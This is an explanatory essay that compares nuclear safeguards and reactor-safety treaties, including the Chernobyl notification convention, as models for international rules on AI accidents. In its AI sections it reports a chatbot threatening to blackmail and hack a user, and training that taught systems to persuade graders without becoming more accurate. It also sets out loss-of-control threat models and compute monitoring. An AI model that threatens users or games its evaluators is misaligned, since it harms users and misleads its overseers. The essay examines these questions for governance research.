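# Nuclear Safety Conventions and Nonproliferation Safeguards as a Model for AI Accident Risk

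## Two nuclear dangers, two sets of rules, and the question for AI

International law treats two nuclear dangers separately. The first is diversion, which means taking declared nuclear material out of peaceful use, above all for weapons. For example, a government might secretly remove plutonium from its civilian nuclear programme to build a bomb. The second is accidents. An electricity company can run a reactor for its licensed purpose and still lose the cooling, causing the core to melt. Nuclear safety is the effort to prevent accidents at nuclear installations and to limit the harm when they happen. Each danger has its own treaties, which differ in what they require of states and in what outsiders may do when a state falls short.

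People who propose international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often take nuclear law as their model, but it matters which half of that law they mean. An AI system can cause harm that somebody intends, or harm that neither its maker nor its user wants. Nuclear rules against diversion resemble a ban on intended harm. Whether AI also needs something like the reactor safety treaties, which address accidents, is less settled.

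### The treaties on each side

Two treaties contain most of the law on diversion. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature in October 1956. It set up the Agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy while ensuring, so far as it can, that its help furthers no military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments adopted in 1968, aims to keep nuclear weapons from spreading beyond five recognised powers, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. The treaty requires its other parties to accept safeguards, which are IAEA accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material.

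The accident treaties came later, two of them within months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) requires states to tell others promptly about an accident that may affect them. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (1986) sets out how an affected state can ask for help and how others can give it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) commits states with civil nuclear power plants to basic safety obligations and to peer review, in which governments examine one another's safety reports but have no power to punish.

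The law on diversion depends on how nuclear material is used. The same plutonium is lawful in reactor fuel but unlawful in a bomb, and inspectors try to determine which it is going into. A meltdown at a reactor generating electricity therefore does not violate the NPT, however many people it harms.

### An inspector and an adviser

The IAEA works on both safety and safeguards, but its powers over safety are much weaker. It has legal authority to inspect for diversion of nuclear material, while its safety standards bind a state only where the Agency assists that state's operations or the state chooses to adopt them.

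That inequality is mostly absent from the Agency's founding text. Article III of the IAEA Statute gives safeguards and safety standards nearly the same reach. Both apply to activities that use what the Agency supplies, and to other activities only where states ask for it. Article XII sends one body of inspectors to check both. In projects under the Agency's safeguards, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" and are to determine whether the state has kept its promise against military use and followed the prescribed health and safety measures. They report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not act, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return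 of materials.

The NPT drove the two roles apart by turning safeguards from something a state might request into an obligation for nearly every state without nuclear weapons. No treaty did the same for the Agency's safety standards. The Convention on Nuclear Safety creates its own duties but does not make those standards compulsory. So an inspector who cannot account for plutonium may set off a procedure that ends at the Security Council, while a safety expert who finds a badly run reactor is normally there by invitation and leaves recommendations.

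The drafters of 1956 put diversion and accident in the same article, so the two dangers were not so unlike that lawyers had to separate them from the beginning. The separation seems to result at least as much from what states would later agree to as from the nature of the two dangers, and this bears on the analogy with AI.

Legal authority also does not guarantee access. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the Agency had stopped all in-field verification in Iran, its compulsory role, in February (IAEA, 2026). Its advisory role continued. In the same statement he reported that the Agency's emergency centre was working around the clock and that its experts were ready to travel to the region if a nuclear accident happened there.

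The IAEA's budget reflects this legal difference. For 2026, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification, or 39% of an operational regular budget of €436.1 million. Nuclear safety and nuclear security together receive €42.8 million, or 10%. Of that, €7.3 million goes to nuclear security, which protects material and plants against theft, sabotage and attack rather than accidents. Safety gets the remaining €35.4 million or so, roughly a fifth of what verification gets. This includes €12.2 million for the safety of nuclear installations and €5.1 million for incidents and emergencies.

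The gap looks smaller when all sources of funds are included, with €223.7 million for verification and €139.1 million for safety and security. But €61.3 million of the safety and security money is for operational work that the regular budget does not cover, so the Agency must find donors for it. Of that €61.3 million, €43.0 million is for security.

These sums show how little of the safety work states have handed to an international body, not how much the world cares about reactor accidents. The Agency employs the people who carry out safeguards inspections, while operators and national regulators pay for most of reactor safety. Not all members accept this distribution. In February, the main bloc of developing countries called for a regular budget balanced across the Agency's three statutory pillars, one of which is promoting peaceful uses (G77, 2026). No pillar is set to get extra money.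 In May, the bloc noted that the draft update for 2027 keeps the programme as approved and again leaves out the adjustment for rising prices, which amounts to a further cut of 3.8% (G77, 2026).

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

By 2019, most writers on AI similarly divided its risks into two kinds, misuse and accidents, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). In their account, misuse covers people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, such as by fabricating a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a moving bomb. Accidents are harms that arise when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

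Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure. A technology can change the conditions under which people decide, so that even careful and well-meaning people run larger risks. Their example is the European railway system before 1914. Its interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one disputed reading of the First World War, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them.

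The three categories point to different remedies. A government tries to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or denying that person access, and to prevent accidents by making engineers more patient, competent or cautious. When the cause is structural, changing one person's conduct does little to reduce the risk. A single event can belong to more than one category. An Uber test car killed someone in early 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. How much such cases undermine the categories is disputed.

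Even so, the division has lasted. The organisers of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit used two headings, misuse risks and loss of control risks, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes loss of control as well as everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code.

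The comparison with nuclear law needs a narrower definition of misuse than the 2019 one, so misuse here means harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. On the widest of these readings, a system that obediently helps a criminal is misaligned with society, so misuse and misalignment overlap. To keep them separate, misalignment here means that a system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, though nobody had asked it to make threats.

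Misalignment can arise without any carelessness an outsider would recognise. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict the result. They may set a goal that poorly represents the one they meant, which researchers call goal misspecification. Even when the goal is sound, the model may generalise wrongly from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

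The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment is one possible cause. For loss of control to occur, a system would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, and others think the whole scenario is implausible. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the Report judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

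Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A person can deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case the cause is misuse. A misaligned system may also stay under control because safety measures constrain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows for this possibility but notes a dispute over whether such measures can ever suffice for highly capable systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

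The choice of term therefore affects what a treaty would cover. Rules on loss of control would cover some deliberate acts but leave out every failure that people contained. Rules on misalignment would include those contained failures, which engineers can still learn from with little harm done.

### What a ban on harmful purposes leaves out

A misuse ban is an international rule that forbids developing or using AI for specified harmful purposes. It is the natural counterpart of the NPT and, like the NPT, does not address accidents.

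Suppose a company trains an AI system to advise hospital staff on drug doses. Reviewers approve the answers that seem right, and the training strengthens whatever wins approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which this kind of training taught AI systems to persuade their graders without making their answers correct more often. If the same thing happens here, the system will be persuasive even when its doses are wrong, and patients will be harmed.

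An official enforcing a misuse ban will ask why the company developed the system and why the hospital used it. Both will truthfully give lawful purposes, so the official will have no grounds to intervene before the harm and no violation to pursue afterward. A stricter list of forbidden purposes would not help, because nobody intended the harm.

National law on medical products may well deal with a case of this size. International rules become relevant when the harm crosses borders, or when the country where the system runs cannot stop it alone. At any scale, a system that escapes its developer's control during lawful research does not breach a ban on misuse, just as a meltdown does not breach the NPT. Likewise, a treaty on malfunctions would hardly apply to a cyberattack carried out with a system that works exactly as designed.

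### Three answers

Does AI, then, need a second body of rules for misaligned systems, alongside any ban on misuse? Three answers are on offer.

One option is a separate accident regime, with international rules on preventing, reporting and responding to unintended failures. States would have to notify one another promptly of serious AI accidents and might submit their safety practices to peer review, much as they do for reactors. The option is politically attractive because a government can report an accident without confessing to a crime, so it may accept duties that it would refuse in a treaty built on suspicion. The proposal depends on somebody being able to tell early enough whether an event was an accident or an attack.

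Another answer is a single regime over development. Its premise is that the same powerful models are the source of both dangers, so states should control the building of such models, whatever their purpose. A typical rule would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. It would cover sincere and malicious developers alike, so inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. It would also be far more demanding for states, because it would restrict work that is lawful, profitable and, in most cases, harmless.

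The remaining answer is to have no nuclear-style regime and to rely on national law, company practice and looser contacts between governments. The argument for this is that AI models are software, whereas plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, and a reactor stays where it was built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them. This objection applies most strongly to copying safeguards, which need something to count, and less to a notification duty, which needs only a government that knows of an accident and is willing to report it.

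## Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article II of the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons agrees not to make them, acquire them or accept control of them from anyone else. Article III requires each such state to accept safeguards, which check that it keeps this promise, under an agreement it negotiates with the IAEA. The preamble of the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* repeats that requirement. Article III also bars exports of nuclear material, and of equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards.

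The treaty leaves the working rules to a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). It covers uranium, thorium and plutonium in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, and full accounting begins once the material is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. The "exclusive purpose" of safeguards is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives. They aim to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Because the agreement includes "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

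### Declarations, seals and inspections

The state makes the first count of its nuclear material through a national accounting system. It divides its nuclear plants into material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Soon after the agreement takes effect, the state sends the Agency an initial report on all the material covered. It then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. It also describes each plant's design so that the Agency can decide where to measure and what to watch. If an unusual incident suggests that more than an agreed amount of material is missing, the state must report it without delay.

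Inspectors then test the state's figures by comparing the reports with plant records, counting items, taking samples and checking the instruments. Between visits they rely on seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and on cameras to record movements. A power reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the core of such a reactor can stay under seal while inspectors check the rest of the fuel, and they look inside when the operator next opens it.

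Routine inspectors may visit only agreed points in a plant. They normally give the state 24 hours' or a week's notice, although the Agency may make some visits unannounced. If the state's information seems inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection at other locations, but it must consult the state first. The model agreement also caps inspection time, with a maximum of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor.

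### How much plutonium could go missing

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the books, so MUF is the difference between that amount and the physical count.

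Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a reactor, where the fuel comes in separate, numbered assemblies. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles liquids or powders, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and tanks. The model agreement therefore calls for a statement of how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Inspectors still have to judge whether measurement error can explain the discrepancy.

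The Agency judges how large a gap matters using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, including what would be lost in processing. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Some critics consider the plutonium figure too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms.

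How soon inspectors need to notice missing material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The Agency's estimates of this conversion time assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary workshops. The 2001 edition of its glossary set detection goals roughly equal to the conversion times.

| Material | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
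|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds or mixtures | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A large power reactor discharges roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, or 25 significant quantities. Such a reactor produces about 1 gigawatt of electricity from 3 gigawatts of heat. If it runs for 90% of the year, it generates nearly 1,000 gigawatt-days of heat. Modern fuel yields around 50 gigawatt-days per tonne, so the operator removes about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium.

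While the plutonium stays in the fuel assemblies, inspectors can account for it by counting the assemblies. Reprocessing plants chop up and dissolve the fuel to extract the plutonium, and from then on inspectors have to measure it. The IAEA expects an error of 1% (one standard deviation) when such a plant closes its material balance, a figure it derived from operating experience in the 1970s.

Suppose a plant reprocesses only this reactor's fuel. It starts the year with 10 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 195, so it should have 15 left. Staff measure 13.5, which makes MUF 1.5 kilograms. The standard deviation of the measurement error is 1% of the year's throughput, or 2 kilograms, so the gap may be only measurement error. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of catching a diversion, with false alarms in 5% of balances, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard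 deviation. Here that is 6.6 kilograms, just below one significant quantity.

Commercial plants are much larger. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. A 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. By the same test, an annual balance would reliably reveal only removals of about 264 kilograms or more, which is more plutonium than a large reactor produces in a year.

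Inspectors have ways to narrow this gap. If they closed the balance every month with the same percentage error, they could detect a monthly loss of about 22 kilograms, though someone might avoid detection by taking smaller amounts over more months. They also use cameras and seals and spend far more time at such plants. The model agreement's yearly ceiling for a plutonium plant is 30 inspector-days multiplied by the square root of its annual throughput in kilograms. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms, that is about 2,700 inspector-days. Even so, accounting alone cannot rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large reprocessing plant.

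### Iraq and the material nobody declared

These calculations all start from what the state has declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a Security Council mandate discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons.

The model safeguards agreement already covered all material in peaceful activities, declared or not, so legal scope was not the main problem. But inspectors had concentrated on declared material and had routine access only to agreed points. The IAEA later acknowledged that events in Iraq and then North Korea had shown that it must also look for undeclared material and activities.

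The Agency began a reform effort called Programme 93+2 in 1993. It adopted some measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol has to report on much more than its stocks of nuclear material, such as its uranium mines, some nuclear research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and may take environmental samples, in which a few stray particles can reveal undeclared enrichment or reprocessing.

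Before the protocol, the Agency could mainly conclude that a state's declaration was correct. The protocol gives it more information and access, so it can also assess whether the declaration is complete. When it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

The IAEA reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had additional protocols in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the Agency's own summary. For only 75 of the 137 did the Agency draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.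 For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether the states had any undeclared material.

### From a failed check to the Security Council

If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy or cannot get access, the Director General takes the matter to the Board, which can call on the state to act urgently. Under the model agreement, the Board can go further without proof of diversion if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It may then report the state to the Security Council and use the other measures in the Agency's Statute. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

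This rule puts much of the burden on the state, but enforcement still depends on politics. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the Agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, but the Council took no action.

The Security Council did act against Iran at first. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, after which inspectors found violations and the Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

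The Board again found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the same month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The Board did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In November the Agency was still "not able to conclude" that no declared material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

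Before the 2025 strikes, the Agency estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 440 kilograms. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but inspectors have been unable to track it for about eighteen months. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had told the same meeting that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats against Iran had ended.

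### Bushehr's fuel and Bushehr's safety

Since February 2026, the Agency has carried out on-site verification in Iran only at Bushehr, the country's one working nuclear power plant, which inspectors visited in September. At a reactor, inspectors check whether the fuel assemblies are in their recorded locations and whether anyone has used the reactor to make undeclared plutonium. They can establish both without learning whether the cooling pumps work, so accounting for all the fuel does not rule out an imminent meltdown.

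No treaty on reactor safety fills that gap in Iran. TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011) reported that, shortly before Bushehr began supplying electricity, an IAEA deputy director general warned that Iran would be the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's legal office still listed Iran as a non-party on 24 February 2026. Iran therefore had no duty under that convention to submit safety reports for peer review.

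This does not prove that Bushehr is unsafe. In September 2026 Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the Agency that the plant "enjoys all safety standards", but a successful safeguards inspection gives other governments no way to check that claim. The inspection also leaves out the danger of attack, which belongs to nuclear security and would not show up in a count of the fuel. Reuters' *Iran accuses UN nuclear watchdog of inaction, warns of risk from attacks* (2026) reports that in April Iran's atomic energy chief complained that Bushehr had been a target four times and warned of a radioactive release.

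The model agreement deliberately keeps inspectors out of safety work. They must follow the plant's health and safety procedures and avoid affecting its safety, and they may not operate equipment or direct staff. The Agency may ask only for information it needs for safeguards, and may share what it learns only with the Board and with staff who need it for safeguards duties. Read literally, this limit on sharing would stop an inspector who noticed a failing pump from telling the Agency's safety experts.

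The accounts record accidents only as changes in the stock of nuclear material. The Agency's bookkeeping has a code, LA, for material lost irretrievably in an operational accident or through theft. Accounting can also help with safety by chance. In 2005 the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed cell. The leak had gone unnoticed for months, and accounts that did not balance helped to reveal it. Accounting could help because the leak had moved material, but it cannot detect a worn pump or a badly trained crew before an accident happens.

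### What a count of chips would show

Some proposals for AI borrow directly from this system. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes one in which an international agency would monitor advanced AI chips and verify that their owners use them for safe purposes, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Wasil's main reservation is about enforcement, since the IAEA cannot punish a state, and a major power can leave an agreement or block action in the Security Council.

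Counting could still work fairly well. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so an honest inventory should balance exactly. Inspectors with access to a data centre's records might also estimate how much computation a company had used to train a model and whether it had crossed a compute threshold. They would face the same problem as inspectors in Iraq, because even a perfect inventory of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre. If a treaty banned all training above a certain size, as some drafts based on chip control would, inspectors could test compliance directly by checking how much computation was used.

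But a check on computation could not show whether a permitted system was aligned. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin, and it kept going to the coin's usual place after they moved the coin. The agent would have been more likely to learn to follow the coin if they had varied its position during training. An inspector could have recorded the same chips, amount of computation and declared purpose in both cases. The declared purpose is particularly uninformative, because a company can truthfully declare a lawful purpose for a hospital system that recommends wrong doses.

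AI also has no close equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, so inspectors have a physical reason to track its quantity. More computation generally produces a more capable model, which may make a failure more serious, but a large model can be better aligned than a small one. More accurate instruments would help inspectors account for the plutonium at a reprocessing plant, but even an exact record of computation would not show whether a model is aligned. Inspectors would have to test the trained model itself, and it might behave differently once people began to use it.

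## Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. No worldwide treaty then obliged a state to warn others about a nuclear accident, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days. That summer, governments wrote a convention that made such warnings a legal duty. The convention is the obvious nuclear model for any duty to report AI accidents across borders, so it matters how much discretion it gives the state that has the accident.

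### Sixty-eight hours

Moscow knew about the explosion on the day it happened. On 26 April, Makukhin, the first deputy minister of power, informed the Communist Party's Central Committee in *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), which put the explosion at 01:21. The KGB's Kiev office also sent Moscow a secret report that day, available from the Wilson Center as *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP* (1986), which gave the time as 01:25. Most later accounts use 01:23.

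Other countries learned of the accident from their own instruments. Sweden recorded raised radiation levels as early as 27 April, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. At 9 a.m. on Monday 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm noticed abnormal radiation and assumed one of their reactors was leaking. They found no leak, but workers' clothing was radioactive and radiation on the ground outside was four to five times the normal level, Time reported. About 600 people had to leave the plant, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. If the Soviet Union had promptly warned Sweden, the staff would not have had to search their own plant for a leak.

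Wind patterns pointed to the Soviet Union, where officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. According to The Citizen (2018), they stopped denying it after learning that Sweden was preparing a report to the IAEA. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, a television newsreader announced in four sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and that the government had set up a commission. The statement did not mention when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped or where it was going.

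| Event | Moscow time | Hours after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor 4 explodes | Saturday 26 April, about 01:23 | 0 |
| Evacuation of Pripyat, the plant workers' town, begins | Sunday 27 April, about 14:00 | 37 |
| Forsmark staff notice abnormal radiation | Monday 28 April, 11:00 (09:00 in Sweden) | 58 |
| Soviet television announces the accident | Monday 28 April, 21:00 | 68 |

Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later blamed the delay on a failure to understand how large the accident was and to realise that contamination would cross the border. The authorities certainly understood the local danger by Sunday afternoon, when they evacuated a town of nearly 50,000 people, but that does not prove they knew fallout was heading for Scandinavia. The difference between knowing about the local danger and knowing that contamination would cross the border became important in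 the treaty.

### From accident to treaty in five months

On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The Agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

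The notification convention came into force on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had given theirs by signing alone, according to the entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. There was little reason to delay a warning system until more states joined, although Argentina's expert had found such a low number worrying.

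Earlier work did much to speed the negotiations. The United States had proposed similar agreements in 1981 but found too little support. In 1984 the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union helped to draft, so the negotiators could start from an existing text. When a reporter asked whether the new agreement would have changed anything in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

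Governments with nuclear plants also needed public acceptance of nuclear power. Italy's expert told the meeting that his government would struggle to keep developing it without public support. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international safety regime on 14 May, so the country most to blame for the silence favoured a treaty. The negotiators also put off what they could not settle. They left accidents with nuclear weapons to voluntary notice, did not define how serious a release had to be to require notice, and omitted compensation. Blix called the result the common denominator that was achievable.

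### Which accidents count, and what a state must report

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, published in full in the Irish Statute Book, applies to accidents involving facilities or activities of the state itself, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control, so the duty extends to privately run plants. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be one that may cross it, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The article covers any reactor "wherever located", including a submarine's, along with fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and storage, and radioisotopes used in medicine, industry or spacecraft, but it does not cover nuclear warheads.

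Article 1 contains no test of whether a release was deliberate. Australia's expert stated for the record that "accident" included terrorist attacks and sabotage, and Austria's said that people facing the effects would care little about the cause. These were national interpretations, and the convention does not define the word. But they suit its purpose, because neighbouring countries may need to shelter people or test milk before investigators can tell a fault from an attack. The same problem will arise for AI notification rules.

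Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and every state that the release affects or may affect "forthwith", telling them what happened, when and where. It can contact those states directly or through the Agency. It must then promptly send whatever information would help them limit the harm. The article sets no deadline in hours. Under Article 4, the Agency passes the first notice to all parties to the convention, all IAEA members, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations. Article 7 requires each party to name the authority that sends and receives these messages, and a contact point available at all times.

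Article 5 lists the details that the state must provide, so far as it has them:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved;
- its "assumed or established" cause and how it may develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release, and how it may behave over time;
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast where the material will go;
- radiation measurements, and the protective measures taken or planned outside the site.

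The Soviet television statement would have supplied very little of the information on this list. It named the plant and conceded that one reactor had been damaged, but it omitted the weather and release data that a Swedish official would have needed to decide whether to keep cows indoors. Article 5 requires only the information a state has at the time, so a government cannot use an unfinished investigation as a reason to send nothing. It must also add to its report as the emergency develops.

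A government can still mark information as confidential, which restricts how others may use it. Argentina's expert complained that this provision had begun as a good-faith clause, meant to stop recipients from exploiting the information for political or commercial ends. France went further and claimed an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. The convention does not mention such a right.

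### Nuclear weapons and a voluntary promise

Most governments at the talks wanted the duty to notify to cover every nuclear accident, including those involving nuclear weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons, on national security grounds. He also argued that weapons accidents posed too small a risk to the public to justify detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the weapon states would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

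The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. It does not mention weapons, but all the negotiators understood that it was meant to cover weapons accidents. The five recognised nuclear powers then pledged to report any such accidents that might affect other countries. India relied on those pledges when it ratified, though it called the convention defective, and Britain repeated its pledge when it ratified in 1990. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, but the wording creates none. A government that did not report a damaged warhead would be breaking a political promise, but nobody could take it to court under the convention.

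### Who decides that a release matters abroad

The state that has the accident decides, at least at first, whether it must notify others. The Dutch expert pointed out that Article 1 lets that state judge both what counts as "radiological safety significance" and how likely the release is to affect another country. Italy objected and initially refused to join the consensus on scope. When it ratified in 1990, it declared that states should report every accident, including those with only domestic consequences.

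The Netherlands proposed a more objective test, under which an accident serious enough to require extensive emergency measures outside the plant would automatically count as one that might matter abroad. Switzerland proposed a similar test, which would have required a state to notify others once it took measures to protect its own population. At Chernobyl, either test would have required a warning by Sunday afternoon at the latest, when the evacuation of Pripyat began. That was about 31 hours before the television announcement and 21 hours before the alarm at Forsmark. Under the text that governments adopted, Soviet officials could have used the defence Shcherbina gave, that they had not realised the contamination would leave the country.

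This defence would have been imperfect, because Article 1 includes releases that "may" cross a border, and an exploded and burning reactor surely qualifies. The Netherlands accepted the text on the understanding that it implicitly covered accidents requiring large protective measures, and Australia recorded that any doubt should favour notification, but the articles include neither reading. The September conference declined to adopt a Dutch call for voluntary reports in such cases and referred it to the Board for later discussion.

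The American expert argued that the duty should stay with the country where the accident happened, because that country knows most about it and sharing responsibility for reporting among several countries would cause confusion in a crisis. This is a good reason for that country to send the first report, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether a report is due, especially since governments disagree about what is dangerous. Switzerland noted that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation guidance very differently after Chernobyl. Sweden expected neighbouring states to agree on precise trigger levels in separate treaties.

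If a government decides wrongly, other states have few remedies. Under Article 11, the parties to a dispute must try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means. After a year without success, either side can demand arbitration or take the case to the International Court of Justice. But any state may opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins. Verdragenbank's list of declarations shows that 37 parties have done so wholly or in part, including the United States, Russia, China and France, the four countries with the most power reactors. India, Ukraine and Belarus have opted out too. A state that rejects the court's role can neither bring nor face a case there under Article 11, even if the other state accepts that role.

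The convention nonetheless has wide membership. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Iran joined in 2000, so it must report a serious release from its Bushehr reactor even though it is not a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

### Help, a reporting portal and a severity scale

Under the companion convention on assistance, a state can ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened elsewhere. The state that receives the request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to send anyone. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory. By default, it also grants foreign helpers legal immunities and pays for any help not offered for free.

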